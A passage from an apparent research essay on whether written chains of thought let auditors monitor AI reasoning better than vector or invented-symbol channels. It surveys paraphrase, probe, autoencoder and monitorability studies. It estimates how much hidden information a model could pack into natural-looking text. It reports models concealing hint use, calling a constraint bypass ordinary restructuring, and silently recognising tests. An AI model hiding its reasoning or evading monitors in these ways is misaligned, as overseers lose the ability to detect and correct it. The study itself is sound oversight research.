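Other experiments suggest that models use only a small part of a wide channel, as Kuratov and colleagues found with single vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work by Wu and others on models that pass a weighted mixture of tokens at each step. These mixtures could in principle keep an exponentially growing number of lines of reasoning open, but only a few of those lines mattered in practice.

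### Whether text is too narrow

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets out the obvious case against tokens, which is that they discard most of what the model has computed. The model must then either write down more of its intermediate results or compute them again at the next position.

The essay also gives two replies. The tokens may already divide up the space of vectors in the ways that matter, in which case the discarded detail was unnecessary. Early layers may also work better if they can focus on the latest word without having to process everything the late layers worked out. Even so, the essay expresses doubt that the best language for a machine would consist of tokens that stand for "mouth noises".

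So far the drawbacks of the bottleneck look real but moderate. Wang and colleagues' models needed less training text than ordinary ones, but the additional passes cancelled much of this advantage. Training on 400 billion tokens took as much computation as ordinary training on 512 or 600 billion. The better argument for a developer is that the feedback adds less than 1 per cent to the computation for each token when the finished model runs. A company that is running out of good training text might accept the extra training computation. Wang and colleagues also expect larger models to benefit more, though they haven't tested any.

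#### Whether a narrow channel encourages private codes

A narrow channel might also make text less readable. Redwood Research mentions the argument that a tight limit encourages a model to pack as much information as possible into each token, but doesn't take a side. If a model has narrowed 1,000 candidates down to one, writing "the remaining candidate is number 417" takes perhaps seven tokens and conveys 10 bits. In a private code, one token would be enough, because it can distinguish 100,000 cases. If training rewards short answers, it encourages the model to learn such a code. This pressure would be weaker if the model could pass a vector.

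But the incentive in this example comes more from the penalty on each step than from the step's width. A model that isn't penalized for length can write out the seven tokens. A wider channel alongside the text doesn't seem to make a model explain itself more fully either, judging by the shorter reasoning that Wang and colleagues observed. Auditors are probably better off with narrow steps and no penalty for using many of them.

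An extremely dense code would also be easy to notice. To carry the full 16.6 bits per token, a model would have to use all 100,000 tokens equally often and in no predictable order, which would look like random words. A message hidden in natural-looking text can use only the choices the text leaves open. If the next token is "yes" with 60 per cent probability and "no" with 40 per cent, that choice can hold 0.97 bits. If the average token leaves about one bit open, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens can hide at most about 10,000 bits. That is less than a third of what one rounded vector can carry, but enough for 39 encryption keys.

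## What conventional meaning gives an auditor

A channel that passes one number per step, rounded to one of 100,000 levels, is as discrete and as narrow as text, but an auditor can't read it. An auditor can read text because people knew what its words meant before the model existed. This lets the auditor read a new model's chain of thought straight away and look for kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's builders didn't anticipate. How useful this is depends on whether the model uses words as people do and how much of its reasoning it writes down.

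### Meaning as a convention

David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how a sign can have a meaning that nothing in the sign itself determines. On his account, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. In Britain, for example, the convention is to drive on the left, but driving on the right would work too if everyone switched. All of this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

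One of Lewis's examples is the arrangement between Paul Revere and the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston. The sexton would hang one lantern in the belfry if British troops were coming by land, two if they were coming by sea, and none if they stayed where they were. Swapping the signals for land and sea would have worked just as well. The signal was discrete and carried less than two bits. A British soldier who saw two lanterns could have counted them and reported the number without error, but he would not have known what they meant.

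Two steps of a model that train together can arrive at a private code in much the same way. Any code works if both steps use it consistently, and many work equally well, including any rotation of the vectors that the next step undoes. The vectors may then have a settled meaning for the sender and the receiver, while an auditor knows as little as the soldier. The auditor already shares the convention for ordinary words with millions of other people.

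It is less clear whether a language model shares the convention, because Lewis's conditions concern expectations and preferences, and philosophers disagree about whether models have any. But an auditor only needs the model to produce and respond to words roughly as people do.

### Why models start out using words as people do

Developers first train a language model to predict human text. For each token, the training penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Suppose people complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 90 per cent of the time. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.15 bits when the word occurs there. A model that used "Paris" to mean something else, and gave it a probability of 0.001, would incur about 10 bits. Over trillions of tokens, these penalties push the model towards human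 usage.

In a chain of thought, the same network writes the text and reads it back, so it starts from human usage in both roles. This starting tendency is the *natural-language prior*. It explains why developers don't have to teach each new model to reason in words that people understand. There is no such prior for vectors, or for new tokens that a developer invents for a model to reason in, because neither appears in human text.

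Reinforcement learning can weaken the prior, because it usually rewards the final answer regardless of the wording. If writing "however" helps a later step for a reason unrelated to its meaning, and the answers come out right, training strengthens the habit. The same network writes and reads the text, so both roles change together and a new usage needs nobody else's agreement. Developers can counter this with a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from their starting values. Rewarding chains of thought for looking harmless creates a different problem, because training against a monitor can teach a model to obscure its reasoning, according to work cited in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* Text can also carry information that its readers don't notice.

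Even if a model uses every word as people do, its text may reveal little about how it works. A chess program could print each move it considered with a score, and any chess player could read the list. But the scores might come from a network that nobody understands. Similarly, even a small language model can perform thousands of operations in sequence between one token and the next, and the text shows only the resulting token. An auditor can check the intermediate results in a chain of thought and see which considerations the model wrote down, without learning the algorithm that produced them.

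### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning should do little harm if the reasoning depends on what its words mean, but should disrupt it if the reasoning depends on a private code tied to particular tokens. In 2025, researchers used this idea to test an early version of Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 10,000 chains of thought in which it had solved mathematics problems correctly and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase each one in a standard style. They then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had learned only to predict text, to imitate the originals and another copy to imitate the paraphrases. Each copy then wrote its own reasoning for competition problems from the MATH dataset.

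The two copies scored almost the same. The researchers guessed that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and a hidden code. If so, a code could account for at most five times the gap between the copies' scores. They put that limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Written reasoning as a whole raised scores by more than 50 points, so on this estimate a code contributed at most about a seventh of the benefit.

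Another experiment tested whether the model merely needed more tokens to compute with. Copies that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, as did copies that wrote no reasoning. So the content of the reasoning mattered, not only the number of forward passes it allowed.

Paraphrasing is a good test of meaning because it leaves the other two properties alone. The new text uses the same vocabulary at the same number of bits per token, and the researchers discarded paraphrases that were more than 25 per cent longer or shorter than the original. The rounded stream allows no comparable test. To paraphrase a vector, an auditor would have to know which other vectors mean the same, and no community of readers has settled that. Adding a little noise would show only how much precision the next step needs. (Some researchers have proposed surviving a paraphrase as a rule for deciding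 which channels count as interpretable.)

The paraphrases weren't perfectly faithful. In one problem, the original chain contained the correct answer of −2 followed by a proposal to double-check it, but a paraphrase contained a statement that this answer was wrong, before any check. Errors like this would probably lower the score of the copy that learned from paraphrases, which makes the small gap more convincing.

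A code could escape the test in several ways. If the paraphraser consistently turned numbered lists into bulleted ones, a code based on the choice between lists and plain paragraphs would survive. So would a code based on which true statements the model chose to make, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the statements. The copies were also new models, so while their scores show that a model can do about as well without the original wording, the original might still have used a code.

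A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph while the model is still reasoning, so that it has to continue from the new wording. The researchers tried this briefly and found that asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7 per cent, even before any paraphrasing. A change of format can therefore lower a model's accuracy whether or not the model uses a code. The main result also covers only mathematics, in a model from early 2025 that had plenty of room to reason. A newer model under pressure to be brief might behave differently.

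### Reading the reasoning and probing the activations

The paraphrase test compares one text with another, whereas *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* investigates what a monitor loses when the written reasoning disappears. The researchers trained several versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. One wrote its reasoning as bare equations for school mathematics and short sentences for common-sense questions. Two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, fed six vectors back into themselves instead of writing out the steps, and a fourth answered directly.

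The monitors had to detect whether a hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers gave the model each question with and without a hint, in which the user suggested the correct answer. A case counted as hint reliance if the model gave that answer only with the hint. The monitor saw only the run with the hint, and since the hint was always correct, a correct answer didn't show whether the model had relied on it. The original models used hints at very different rates, so the researchers trained all of them to use hints more. After training, the models were right at least 93 per cent of the time with a hint, and their accuracy without one hardly changed.

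Some monitors read text, and others, called *probes*, were small classifiers that used the model's activations as it wrote its answer. The score in the table is the probability that a monitor ranks a random case of hint reliance above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. "Familiar" problems resemble the ones the trained monitors learned from, and their scores are calculated from the scores on new problems and the reported differences.

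| What the monitor used | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Questions, familiar | Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no special training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning, trained monitor | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Activations of the model that writes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI's answer only, trained monitor | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI's vectors turned into words, trained monitor | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
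| Activations of CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

On familiar mathematics problems, a probe on CODI did about as well as a monitor that read written reasoning, but reading the reasoning was the weakest method on the common-sense questions. The results differ largely because the model's answer contradicted its written reasoning more often in mathematics. When the model relied on the hint in mathematics, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. In one example, it calculated 16/20 × 100 = 80 and then gave the hinted answer, 60. On common-sense questions, it usually wrote reasoning that supported the hinted answer, and only 26 per cent of the cases where it relied on the hint had a comparable mismatch.

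To confirm this, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from other questions chosen at random, which made the text and the answer disagree. The monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Detecting such a mismatch requires less than full conventional meaning. A program could catch many of the mathematical cases by comparing the last number in the reasoning with the answer as strings of characters, as long as the model wrote both in the same notation.

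The first row may be the most important one for conventional meaning. Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, scored 0.87 on new mathematics problems with plain English instructions and no training on hint reliance. The probes needed labelled examples, which the researchers could produce because they had run every question twice. An auditor looking for a plot that nobody has seen before has no such labels, but can still read the text.

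CODI's vectors also yielded some readable content without a specially trained decoder. The *logit lens* treats an internal vector as if the model were about to write a token and lists the most likely tokens. For mathematics problems, these were often numbers from the calculation. For common-sense questions, they were mostly fragments or uninformative words. Another method for decoding latent reasoning recovered the expected steps in 71 to 93 per cent of correct answers but only 24 to 36 per cent of incorrect ones. An auditor would mostly want to know what the model did when it departed from the expected solution, and decoding worked least well in those cases.

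These comparisons don't show that written reasoning is dispensable. A monitor given only the question and the answer scored 0.87 on familiar mathematics problems for the model that answered directly, probably because it could detect which questions were too hard for that model without a hint. Question difficulty may therefore account for part of every score. The reasoning was short, about three steps per mathematics problem. The models learned to use hints but had no incentive to hide that use. On new common-sense questions, the probe for SIM-CoT scored 0.53, little better than chance.

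### Text that becomes harder to read

Training can pull tokens away from human usage while making them more useful to the network that receives them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one network to describe a model's activations and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In early experiments, the describing network started reinforcement learning with no practice in writing such descriptions, and some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The alphabet and the bandwidth per token hadn't changed. Giving the network practice beforehand and adding a KL penalty prevented the collapse, but its writing still deteriorated steadily during training.

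Chains of thought in deployed models have changed less drastically. Some reasoning models switch languages in the middle of a problem, and others drop most of their grammar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example in which GPT-5.5 wrote "Need perhaps no analysis?" and GPT-5.6 Sol replaced prose with a formula and an arrow to its answer. A reader who knows the physics can still follow both. The example isn't typical, because the prompt told the models to alternate upper-case and lower-case letters, which may have encouraged them to write less.

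A more worrying possibility for monitoring is that the words remain readable but there are fewer of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure this, OpenAI had one model perform a task while another, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done, such as whether a hint affected its answer, which steps it took, or whether it was exploiting a flaw in a coding test. The score is essentially the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so catching 80 per cent and clearing 90 per cent would give 0.72.

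When the monitor read only the chain of thought, its average score was lower for Astra than for the other model at most reasoning lengths, although the gap narrowed for long chains. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In three of the test environments, the gap largely disappeared when both models wrote long chains of similar length.

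Length doesn't explain everything. In one test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. However, Astra's visible actions and final answers gave the monitor more evidence than its predecessor's did.

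The reason Astra writes shorter chains has not been established. Its reported architecture might let it do more computation before each token, its training might have encouraged brevity, or the tasks might simply be easier for it, and these tests don't distinguish between the explanations. Whatever the cause, the monitor became less accurate even though the channel was as discrete and narrow as before and still consisted largely of ordinary words. Conventional meaning lets an auditor understand what a model writes, but the model may still leave out what matters.

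### Translating vectors into words

The strongest reply to the case for text is that the channel itself might not need conventional meaning if a program could reliably translate activations into English. An auditor could let the model pass vectors and read the translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have built a translator of this kind, a *natural language autoencoder*, for several of Anthropic's Claude models.

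The autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector $h$ in the place where the embedding of a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Calling them $V$ and $R$, training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

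The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradients. The verbalizer writes tokens, which block gradients, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this approach with sparse autoencoders, an older method that breaks a vector into items from a learned dictionary. Researchers then have to work out what those items mean, whereas the verbalizer's description is already in English.

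However, the formula doesn't require the English to make sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that had produced each activation. The verbalizer's readability therefore depends on the same prior that makes a chain of thought readable. The researchers think that enough further optimization would probably turn its descriptions into a private code, but they haven't seen this so far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

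#### What the translations get right

The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average vector and 1 if it reproduces every vector exactly. This fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and reached 0.6 to 0.8 with reinforcement learning.

The translations have helped to explain real behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The eventual language appeared in descriptions of the model's activations long before the model wrote anything in it, as if the model had concluded that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated only the prompt into English.

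A translation can also reveal what the model's readable text leaves out. The researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test as a test, using descriptions from 50 random positions in each response. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such signs in more than 5 per cent of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned that it was being tested. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. However, in a test where a model had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the text revealed more than the descriptions did, because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response and the 50 positions often missed it.

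#### What they get wrong

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Its claims were more accurate about general themes than about details, and more likely to be true when they recurred at several positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other methods.

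*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 40 conversations in which a scoring model compared the true description of an activation with alternatives. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, the true one scored higher only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify its activation while giving an auditor little basis for telling which of its claims are true.

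The training objective helps explain this. Squared error rewards descriptions that lead to a good single guess at the vector, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) points out that descriptions with different meanings can earn the same reward. Suppose one description fits a coordinate that is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For both, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the reward can't favour the correct description.

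Chen proposes rewarding descriptions for how well they predict the whole range of possible activations. On three families of open models, this reward limited the growth of unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful for predicting behaviour. Chen found that such details increased during ordinary training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims. The two studies used different models, and their measures may not be comparable.

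More training does not reliably improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, the influence of a misleading hint, or a silent fabrication. All the scores improved early in training, but some later fell. Using activations from several layers and positions together, along with other changes, improved the results and reduced false claims.

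#### Whether rounding would matter to a translator

A translator should work about as well on the rounded stream as on the raw one. In the 256-level example, rounding adds a mean squared error of about 0.0003 to coordinates with a variance of 1. The autoencoders leave 0.2 to 0.4 of the variance unexplained, which is roughly 600 to 1,200 times the rounding error. Even errors as large as those 4-bit rounding introduced in a large model would increase the translator's existing error by less than a twentieth.

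Rounding wouldn't help the translator either. A dictionary needs symbols that recur, but a neural translator can handle a vector it has never seen because similar vectors tend to have similar meanings. It relies on distances between vectors, which rounding preserves almost exactly. If a developer numbered the rounding levels at random, the translator would need the table that maps those numbers back to the levels.

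Each description has fewer than 500 tokens, which could carry at most 8,300 bits, about a quarter of the capacity of one rounded vector. Translating 10,000 steps at that length would still produce up to 5 million tokens, which would take about 250 hours to read at the speed assumed earlier. Variance explained is also a poor guide to which information is missing. If all 4,096 coordinates vary equally, each accounts for only 0.02 per cent of the variance, so a translator could omit one with almost no loss of reward, even if that coordinate carried the signal to begin an agreed plan.

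The omission would not affect the model, since the next step receives the vector and not its translation. With text, an auditor at least sees the same symbols that the next step receives, and can change one of them exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to intervene through a translation while a model was writing a rhyme that would have ended in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, turned the change into a vector and added it to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

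A developer could instead pass on only the vector the reconstructor produces from the description. All the information would then go through English text, and the channel would no longer be a vector stream. The next step would lose 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, at least until the model learned to work with what remained.

A translator for a true vector stream would also be harder to train and check than the existing ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the text behind every activation, so they could start with summaries of that text and later check the verbalizer's claims against it. After 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, an auditor would have the prompt and 1,000 vectors, but no text of the steps in between. The auditor might be unable to tell a false claim about step 600 from a true one by reading alone.

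## Channels that have some of the three properties but not all

Text differs from the rounded stream in both bandwidth and conventional meaning. Existing systems help separate these two properties because some have low bandwidth but are unreadable, while others have high bandwidth but use some words. Their developers mostly wanted faster or more accurate models, so few of the experiments include an auditor.

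| Channel | Discrete | Bits per step, at most | Conventional meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 64 invented symbols | yes | 6 | no |
| 100 numbers with 10 levels each, sent between trained agents | yes | 332 | no |
| Weighted mixture of word embeddings | no | tens of thousands | partly |
| Ten text tokens at a time | yes | 166 | yes, if they form ordinary text |
| DiffusionGemma's drafts and vectors | partly | thousands or more | partly |
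| Code standing for part of a written solution | yes | probably under 20 | only through a decoder |
| Vector of 1,280 numbers standing for part of a written solution | no | 20,480 | only through a decoder |

The figure "tens of thousands" assumes a vector of a few thousand 16-bit numbers. The systems also differ in training, size and computation, so differences in their results may not come from any of the three properties.

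### Invented symbols in place of words

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained language models to reason in new symbols. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 tokens to a model's vocabulary, with labels such as A, M and BA. After the question, the model can write only these symbols, up to 128 of them, before answering in ordinary language. Each symbol carries 6 bits, so a full trace carries about 768 bits, as much as 46 tokens of text. The channel is discrete and narrower than text, but its symbols have no conventional meaning.

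The symbols started with random embeddings, so the model first had to learn a use for them. Ramji and colleagues showed it a question, a written solution, a random string of symbols and the answer, and prevented the answer from attending to the written solution. Information from the solution could reach the answer only through the positions of the symbols, which gave the model a reason to store something useful there. The model then practised producing symbols from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewarded strings of symbols that led to good answers.

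The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The token counts include the final answer.

| Version | % correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Trained to write out its reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 |
| Invented symbols, with reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 |
| Invented symbols, before reinforcement learning | 88.0 | 173 |
| Written steps gradually removed, nothing in their place | 88.6 | 169 |
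| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 |

Reasoning in the invented symbols came within two points of written reasoning and used less than a tenth as many tokens. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 0.4 points. Both comparisons probably understate how well written reasoning can perform, because Ramji and colleagues switched off the mode in which these models normally reason at length.

The low score with pause tokens suggests that the model needs symbols that can vary, not just extra positions to compute in, but the pause-token version had less training. The version with its written steps removed is a more telling comparison, because it had no intermediate symbols and still scored slightly higher than the model with invented symbols did before reinforcement learning. Ramji and colleagues didn't apply reinforcement learning to the version without steps, so much of the final score of the model with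 invented symbols may be due to that training and not to the symbols.

Varying the number of symbols gives better evidence that the symbols matter. Ramji and colleagues repeated the training with between 1 and 512 symbols. Accuracy rose with alphabet size, then levelled off and fell slightly, and 64 symbols worked best overall. A one-symbol alphabet can convey only the length of the trace, which carries about 7 bits of information. The training procedure and the maximum length stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from having different symbols to choose from.

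The order of the symbols matters too. In a separate run, shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent, while shuffling the lines of a written chain of thought lowered it from 92.6 to 81.6. Ramji and colleagues take this as evidence that the model combines the symbols into larger units, as a language does. But the model might just cope badly with sequences unlike those in its training. Giving it the symbols from a different question would test more directly what the symbols contribute, since that sequence would look normal but have the wrong content.

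#### What an auditor could do with the symbols

Ramji and colleagues suggest that their symbols offer "a new intermediate interface" for monitoring, but none of their experiments includes a monitor. The symbols recur, unlike the vectors of the rounded stream, so an auditor could try to write a dictionary with 64 entries. Ramji and colleagues found that a few symbols became much more common than the rest, with frequencies that roughly follow a power law, as word frequencies do. That pattern is weak evidence that the symbols have meaning, because random typing also produces it if one counts the strings between spaces as words.

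One of their examples shows what an auditor would lose. The question asks for the altitude from corner A to side b of a triangle with sides a = 13, b = 14 and c = 15. In the usual labelling, A is one end of side b, so the question makes no sense as it stands. In the written chain of thought, the model noticed this and switched to another labelling that fitted the question's apparent intent. In the version with invented symbols, it gave the answer 12 and called the side of length 14 "BC", without mentioning any difficulty. An auditor who read only that version would have to discover independently that the model had reinterpreted the question.

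A log of the symbols also omits some of the information the answer depends on, because the answering model attends to the activations stored at each symbol's position, which hold far more than 6 bits. If the symbols count as unreadable, 128 steps of a model as deep as the smallest Gemma have an opaque serial depth of about 575,000 operations.

On harder problems, much of the reasoning apparently moved back into words. Qwen3-8B with invented symbols averaged 3,438 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. At most 128 of these could be invented symbols, so more than 3,300 were ordinary text in the answer. The limit on symbols may have kept this text visible, and with a higher limit, reinforcement learning might have moved more of the work into symbols.

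### Rounded messages between trained agents

The closest experiment to the rounded stream is in *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2023), which predates the current dispute. They trained pairs of small networks to play a guessing game. A sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver uses the message to pick the object from a set of candidates. The message is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and they rounded each number to one of a few equally spaced levels. They trained some pairs with rounding, using the straight-through estimator, and added it to others only after training.

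Messages of 100 numbers, each rounded to one of 10 levels, worked as well as continuous ones in all four versions of the game. The receiver always found the right object among 10,000 when each object was a combination of four attributes. Among 100 photographs, it picked the right one 96 per cent of the time.

Carmeli and colleagues then varied the number of levels and the length of the message in the version with four attributes. Longer messages improved accuracy greatly, while more levels had a smaller effect. With 50 numbers and rounding during training, accuracy reached its maximum at every number of levels, including two. When they rounded only after training, messages of that length needed more than four levels. Picking one object out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, and 50 two-level numbers can carry 50 bits, so even the coarsest version had more than enough capacity. Coarse rounding can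 therefore leave communication intact when the message contains enough numbers.

Carmeli and colleagues also compared rounding with an older method that, like text, sends one symbol at a time from a fixed alphabet. Using a single symbol from an alphabet of 100, the sender produced only 58 different messages for 1,000 objects. Allowing several symbols gave the sender a million possible messages, but accuracy still dropped when there were many candidates. They attribute this to the difficulty of training networks through such a channel. Both methods are discrete, so discreteness can't explain why rounding did so much better.

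They wanted discrete messages partly because they thought natural communication between people and machines requires them. They also write that quantization "renders the neural network discrete by definition", which is what the developer in the thought experiment would tell the regulator. But the experiments don't test whether a person can understand the messages, and rounding gives no reason to expect it. The sender used a different message for each of the 1,000 test objects, so an auditor who had matched 999 messages to their objects might still not recognize the last.

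These networks were far smaller than a language model, and each message went from sender to receiver once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a stream in which every rounded vector helps determine the next.

#### Whether discrete messages are easier for strangers

An auditor resembles a receiver that didn't train with the sender. If discreteness makes messages easier for outsiders to interpret, such a receiver should do better with discrete messages than with continuous ones. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents* (2023), using networks that described images to each other. Each speaker-listener pair trained mostly on one kind of image. The researchers then matched speakers with listeners from other pairs and measured how accurately the listeners reconstructed images.

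The discrete version divided the speaker's vector into 32 pieces and replaced each piece with an entry from a codebook. Its average error was 3.7 to 32.1 per cent lower than with plain continuous vectors, depending on the images. However, a variational autoencoder, which sends continuous vectors but adds noise to them during training, did better than the discrete version. The advantage over plain vectors may therefore come from learning a code that tolerates small differences, which doesn't require a finite alphabet.

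### Mixtures of words

Soft tokens reverse the combination in Abstract Chain-of-Thought, since they are continuous and wide but have a connection to words. Where an ordinary model would draw "yes" with a probability of 60 per cent and "no" with 40, a model with soft tokens passes on the weighted average of their embeddings,

$$0.6\,e_{\text{yes}} + 0.4\,e_{\text{no}},$$

and does the same for every other token in the vocabulary with a non-zero probability. An auditor can print the weights and read the words with the largest ones. Nobody uses a mixture of 60 per cent "yes" and 40 per cent "no" as a word, though, so the mixture has no conventional meaning beyond that of its parts.

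Reading the weights is useful only if the mixtures affect the answer. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, tested whether they do so in place of written reasoning. They had a model answer a question with written reasoning, then replaced the reasoning with soft tokens and compared the probabilities the model gave to the last tokens of its original output. If $D(T)$ is the average difference with the soft tokens in place and $D(\varnothing)$ the difference with no reasoning at all, the share of the reasoning they recover is

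$$R = 1 - \frac{D(T)}{D(\varnothing)}.$$

If removing the reasoning changed the probabilities by 2 bits on average and the soft tokens reduced this change to 1.5 bits, $R$ would be 0.25. $R$ would be 1 for the written reasoning itself.

They applied this test to five models and 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with 1 to 128 latent steps. Soft tokens generally failed to recover the written reasoning, and what they did recover was not specific to the question, since soft tokens from a different question on the same task did about as well. Adding random noise to the mixtures, as some versions do, made little difference, and feeding back the model's top vector instead of a mixture also failed. An auditor who read the words with the largest weights could therefore find a plausible line of thought that contributed little to the answer.

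Soft tokens also failed the audit's other three tests, which checked whether they kept only the information needed for the output, distinguished questions with different answers, and indicated when the model was likely to give more than one answer. On the last two tests, they did no better than the question's embedding. They seemed to describe the question rather than the reasoning about it.

These models were not trained to use mixtures, which may explain the failure. CODI and SIM-CoT, which train a model to pass vectors to itself, recovered most of the written reasoning on school mathematics problems and did better than vectors from another question. A third trained method, CoLaR, failed this test. To check whether easier questions or a different model explained the difference, Seddik and Fard ran the untrained methods on the same problems with one of the same small models, and found that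 training improved recovery.

The audit shows that a connection to words isn't enough for soft tokens to replace the text reasoning, since untrained mixtures of words failed where vectors with no fixed connection to words succeeded. It doesn't include a model trained to use soft tokens, so it can't show whether the connection would help once a model had learned to depend on them. Replacing all the reasoning is also a demanding test, and soft tokens could still influence an answer without passing it.

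### Wider channels made of text

A developer who finds one token per step too narrow could pass several. A small decoder would turn the model's top vector into a short text, and an encoder would convert that text into the next input. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry 166 bits. This channel would be discrete and readable but ten times as wide as ordinary text. It would be a good test of whether auditors benefit from low bandwidth itself, because the bandwidth would change while conventional meaning stayed roughly the same.

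If the decoder chose each token independently, a model undecided between "New York" and "Los Angeles" might write "New Angeles". Choosing each token based on the previous ones avoids this and lets the decoder learn from ordinary text. If the tokens formed ten parallel streams instead, readers would have no established convention for interpreting them, and the model might develop its own.

Each step would need several pages of text to match the capacity of one rounded vector, though a model would probably use much less. No experiment appears to have compared how well auditors do with one token per step and with several.

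DiffusionGemma already handles many tokens at once, but it is a less clean test because it also passes vectors from one draft to the next. If its block of text, called a canvas, held 256 tokens, the draft's tokens alone could carry about 4,250 bits per revision. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tested the model's monitorability, or how much information a monitor can extract from its reasoning, and found behaviour that ordinary models don't have, such as "non-chronological reasoning", in which the text need not follow the order of the reasoning.

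In an ordinary chain of thought, the model can't use line 10 to write line 5. With a canvas, it might settle on an answer at the bottom and then fill in a justification above it, and the finished text would look the same as if the justification had come first. An auditor would therefore need the intermediate drafts as well as the final one, and would still have to account for the vectors. We can't infer from the study's generally favourable conclusion about transparency whether wide readable text is safe by itself, because the model combines that text with an unreadable channel and produces both in an unusual order.

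### Whether the answer depends on what the channel carries

A channel may have all the capacity a model needs and contain readable information that the model doesn't use. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by changing what passed through three latent-reasoning systems. In all three, an image-reading network compresses a picture of a written mathematical solution into a few vectors, and a language model learns to produce similar vectors from the question alone before it answers.

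Render-of-Thought (RoT) and CALR each pass 32 continuous vectors, while DLR, the system from *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, passes about six codes from a codebook. Wei and colleagues, who developed CALR, tested all three systems on the same 300 school mathematics problems.

| What the answering model received | RoT, % correct | DLR, % correct | CALR, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and its own vectors or codes | 43 | 53 | 64.3 |
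| Question and those of another problem | 42 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Question and the same ones every time | 43 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Question and random vectors | 1 | 52 | 1.7 |
| Question only | 1 | 51 | 0.8 |
| Its own vectors or codes, no question | 2 | 1 | 61.9 |

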